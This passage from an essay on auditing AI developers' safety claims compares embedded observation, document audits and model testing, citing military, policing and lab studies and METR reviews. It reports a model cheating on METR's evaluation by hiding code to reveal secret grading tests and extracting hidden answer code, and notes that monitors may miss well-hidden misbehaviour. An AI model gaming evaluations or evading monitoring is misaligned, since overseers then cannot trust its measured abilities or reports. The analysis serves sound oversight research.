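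They also saw problems. When the Navy cut one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the researchers thought the risks to the crew were visibly higher. The *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego, which they suspected was partly due to an unusually demanding exercise. They also described the Navy as very reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready.

The political scientist Scott Sagan drew much more pessimistic conclusions about a different part of the military in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons based on formerly classified archives. Sagan found that lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown into range of Soviet warning systems, and that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because somebody had loaded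 a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Observers would probably have missed most of these events because they were rare. If a base has one serious close call every two years, a researcher who visits for six separate weeks has about a 6% chance of being there when it happens. The archives, by contrast, covered many bases over decades. The people who wrote the messages and accident reports also didn't expect a political scientist to read them, so they had less reason to make events look good than someone writing a public safety report would.

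Sagan still had to search for evidence, since the official histories omitted some crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons. The documents also became available years too late for anyone to use them to prevent an accident. An AI auditor would need the equivalent of the classified files while they were still current.

The Berkeley group and Sagan studied different organisations, so although they are often treated as rivals, Sagan's findings don't show that the group was wrong about the carriers. The contrast is more useful as a guide to method. Observation is better for finding small, everyday errors that people fix without recording them, while archives are better for studying rare events serious enough to require a report.

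### Ethnographers in technical workplaces

Most work at an AI company looks more like what ethnographers have watched in laboratories and data offices than like landing aircraft. For her book *Predict and Surveil* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent several years studying how the Los Angeles Police Department used data. She interviewed officers and analysts, rode along on patrols and watched people use the databases.

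One police programme gave people points for things such as gang membership or a violent record, plus one point for every contact with the police. Officers sought out and stopped people with high scores, which could add another point and make the next stop more likely. An auditor could have spotted this risk from the formula alone, but Brayne could also describe how officers used the scores. She also found that officers resisted technology that tracked their own movements.

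A document audit also worked well in Los Angeles. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that police had applied the programme's criteria inconsistently, and that many people it labelled chronic offenders had little record of violence. The department ended the programme soon afterwards. Records covering everyone on the list were better evidence of how common these problems were than a few months of observing patrols would have been.

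The anthropologist Diana Forsythe worked among AI developers from the 1980s, when many of them were building expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. Her essays were published after her death as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001). When she asked developers what their work involved, they mostly talked about solving problems and writing code, but she saw them spend a lot of time in meetings, answering email and helping colleagues, which they didn't count as real work. Similarly, when building their systems, they assumed they could extract an expert's knowledge through interviews, so they tended to miss what the expert did without thinking about it.

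An auditor who relies on interviews could make the same mistake. A safety engineer might describe the official tests in detail but not mention the colleague whom everyone asks before trusting a result, because the engineer doesn't think of talking to that colleague as part of the process.

Florian Jaton, a sociologist, spent over two years in a Swiss image-processing laboratory for *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). One team there was developing software to find the most important parts of a picture, and to judge it they first needed pictures with the right answers marked. The team chose the pictures, decided what "important" meant and had online workers do the marking. These choices determined in advance what would count as a good program. Model evaluations depend on similar choices. A company might report that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and an observer who was present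 when the test was designed would know whether the team chose those requests because they were realistic or because they were easy to grade.

These studies are better at explaining how something happens than at showing how common it is. Forsythe and Jaton both observed research laboratories, which don't have the same commercial pressure as a company about to launch a product. The systems Forsythe saw are also long obsolete. Neither study tested whether a good auditor could have learned the same things more cheaply.

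### What METR found from documents and from testing

METR's May 2026 review shows what an auditor can do mostly from documents. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR read the report and some non-public material and decided that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion.

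Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And the report argued mainly that the model could not fully automate research, but a large speedup short of full automation could also be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So the document audit showed that Anthropic had argued badly for a conclusion that was probably true. A model test alone could not have shown this. The audit did not establish how the staff worked with the model every day. An observer could have watched some of the people surveyed and compared their answers with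 what they delegated to the model, though this would have taken weeks and covered only a few of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the OpenAI model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR was using to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

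| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, but for this part of its independent evaluation it relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

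The test did reveal a lot about how the model behaved. METR was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly obvious, and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, which the company had shared. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. That is only weak evidence, since a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that a model hides well. METR acknowledged that if later models seem better behaved, they may just have learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

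OpenAI's power to approve METR's post weakened the result further. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information, and METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions or tone at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For this reason, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

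### One claim checked three ways

A developer might claim that "no model is used internally before its safety tests are finished and reviewed". This wording must be more precise before anyone can check the claim. Testers have to use a model to test it, so "used" must mean used for other work. "Model" should include unfinished versions, or the company could call anything it hasn't reviewed an experiment. "Finished" should refer to a list of tests the company fixed in advance. "Reviewed" should mean that a named person read the results and had the power to say no.

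| Method | What the assessor would collect | What would refute the claim | How the assessor could be fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The model's answers and scores | Almost nothing, because scores don't show who used the model or when | The company supplies a different version, or the model recognises the test or cheats |
| Document audit | Test results, signed reviews, and logs of who ran which model | One logged use for ordinary work before the review | Missing logs, a model under another name, a backdated signature |
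| Embedded observation | What staff run at their desks, what happens in reviews, how people talk about exceptions | Seeing someone use an unreviewed model for ordinary work | Staff keep quiet, the observer is elsewhere, or the observer mistakes one model for another |

Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday. On Wednesday, forty engineers start using it, under the name "research build", to write code. The safety tests finish the following Tuesday. A manager signs the review that Thursday, and the company announces the model to all its staff the same afternoon.

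A company can break its own rule and still produce a harmless model, so an outside evaluator who gets the model a week later may find nothing wrong with it even though the company's claim to have followed the rule is false.

A document auditor who compares the signed review with the announcement would find them in the right order. To catch the forty engineers, the auditor needs the raw usage logs. The auditor should start with everything that ran on the company's computers that week and ask for each model's review, because the company's own list of models might leave out a "research build". With complete logs, this method could settle the question for a whole year.

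An observer might find out on the first day that staff are using a model that hasn't passed review, if an engineer at the next desk remarks that the new model is much better at fixing bugs. But the observer would need to check the remark, because the engineer could mean a model that passed its review in the spring.

The observer can also learn more about whether the manager could realistically have said no. By Thursday, forty people had relied on the model for eight days, so refusing would have meant taking it away in the middle of their work. An observer in the review meeting might hear someone point this out, but the signed form would not show it.

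Seeing no violation is much weaker evidence. Suppose the company brings 24 models into internal use over a year and breaks the rule for two of them, at random. An observer present for six of these introductions has about a 45% chance of being there for at least one violation, and may not notice it. Complete logs would contain both violations. The observer can still help the auditor judge whether the logs are complete, for example by noticing that one team runs its models on a separate set of machines.

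### Where observation adds most

Watching the people who built a model does not directly show what the model can do, such as whether it can help design a pathogen. An observer can sometimes explain why a test result deserves less trust. For example, the team may have dropped the hardest questions because they took too long to run. Someone then has to restore those questions and test the model again.

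Observation is most useful for checking claims about practice, unless complete logs already record every instance of a step. An observer has the advantage when a rule leaves room for judgement, the work happens often, and people rarely write down what they do. Examples include whether staff feel able to raise doubts and how they treat a warning that is probably a false alarm. An observer may completely miss misconduct arranged in private, as Punch missed corruption in Amsterdam.

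Timing matters most for claims about decisions. An observer who was present can report which objections people raised and which ones never reached the minutes, but one who arrives afterwards is no better placed than any other auditor. Embedding someone in December is therefore a poor way to investigate a launch the previous June. Developers make few major decisions in a year, so an observer who wants to see one should arrange to arrive before it and know which meetings matter.

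Airlines already combine methods in a way that AI assessors could copy. If pilots report trouble at one airport, the FAA suggests sending observers on flights there to learn how large the problem is. If observers find too many unstable approaches, the airline can change the procedure and use flight recorders to see whether crews follow the new one. Helmreich and colleagues also wanted to combine observations with incident reports, surveys and training results, but they called how to do this an unsolved research problem.

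In a joint investigation at an AI company, the observer might contribute most by telling the auditor and evaluator where to look. After hearing about the "research build", the observer could ask the auditor to search the logs for it. The auditor could find that forty people had used it, and the evaluator could test that exact version to see whether using it early had been dangerous. If the logs didn't confirm the story, the observer would avoid publishing a rumour.

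The benefit of adding an observer to an audit is easy to overstate. If an auditor would catch 60% of violations and an observer 45%, and their chances were independent, together they would catch 78%. But their chances are often not independent. A small group that hides a model from the observer may also keep it out of the ordinary logs, and then adding the observer would help much less. However, an observer who learns of hidden machines could raise the auditor's own chance well above 60%.

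Disagreement between the methods can also be useful. If the logs show no violations but three engineers mention using a model before its review, either the logs are incomplete or the engineers mean something different by "review". The auditor can check both possibilities quickly, but would have had no reason to do so without the observer.
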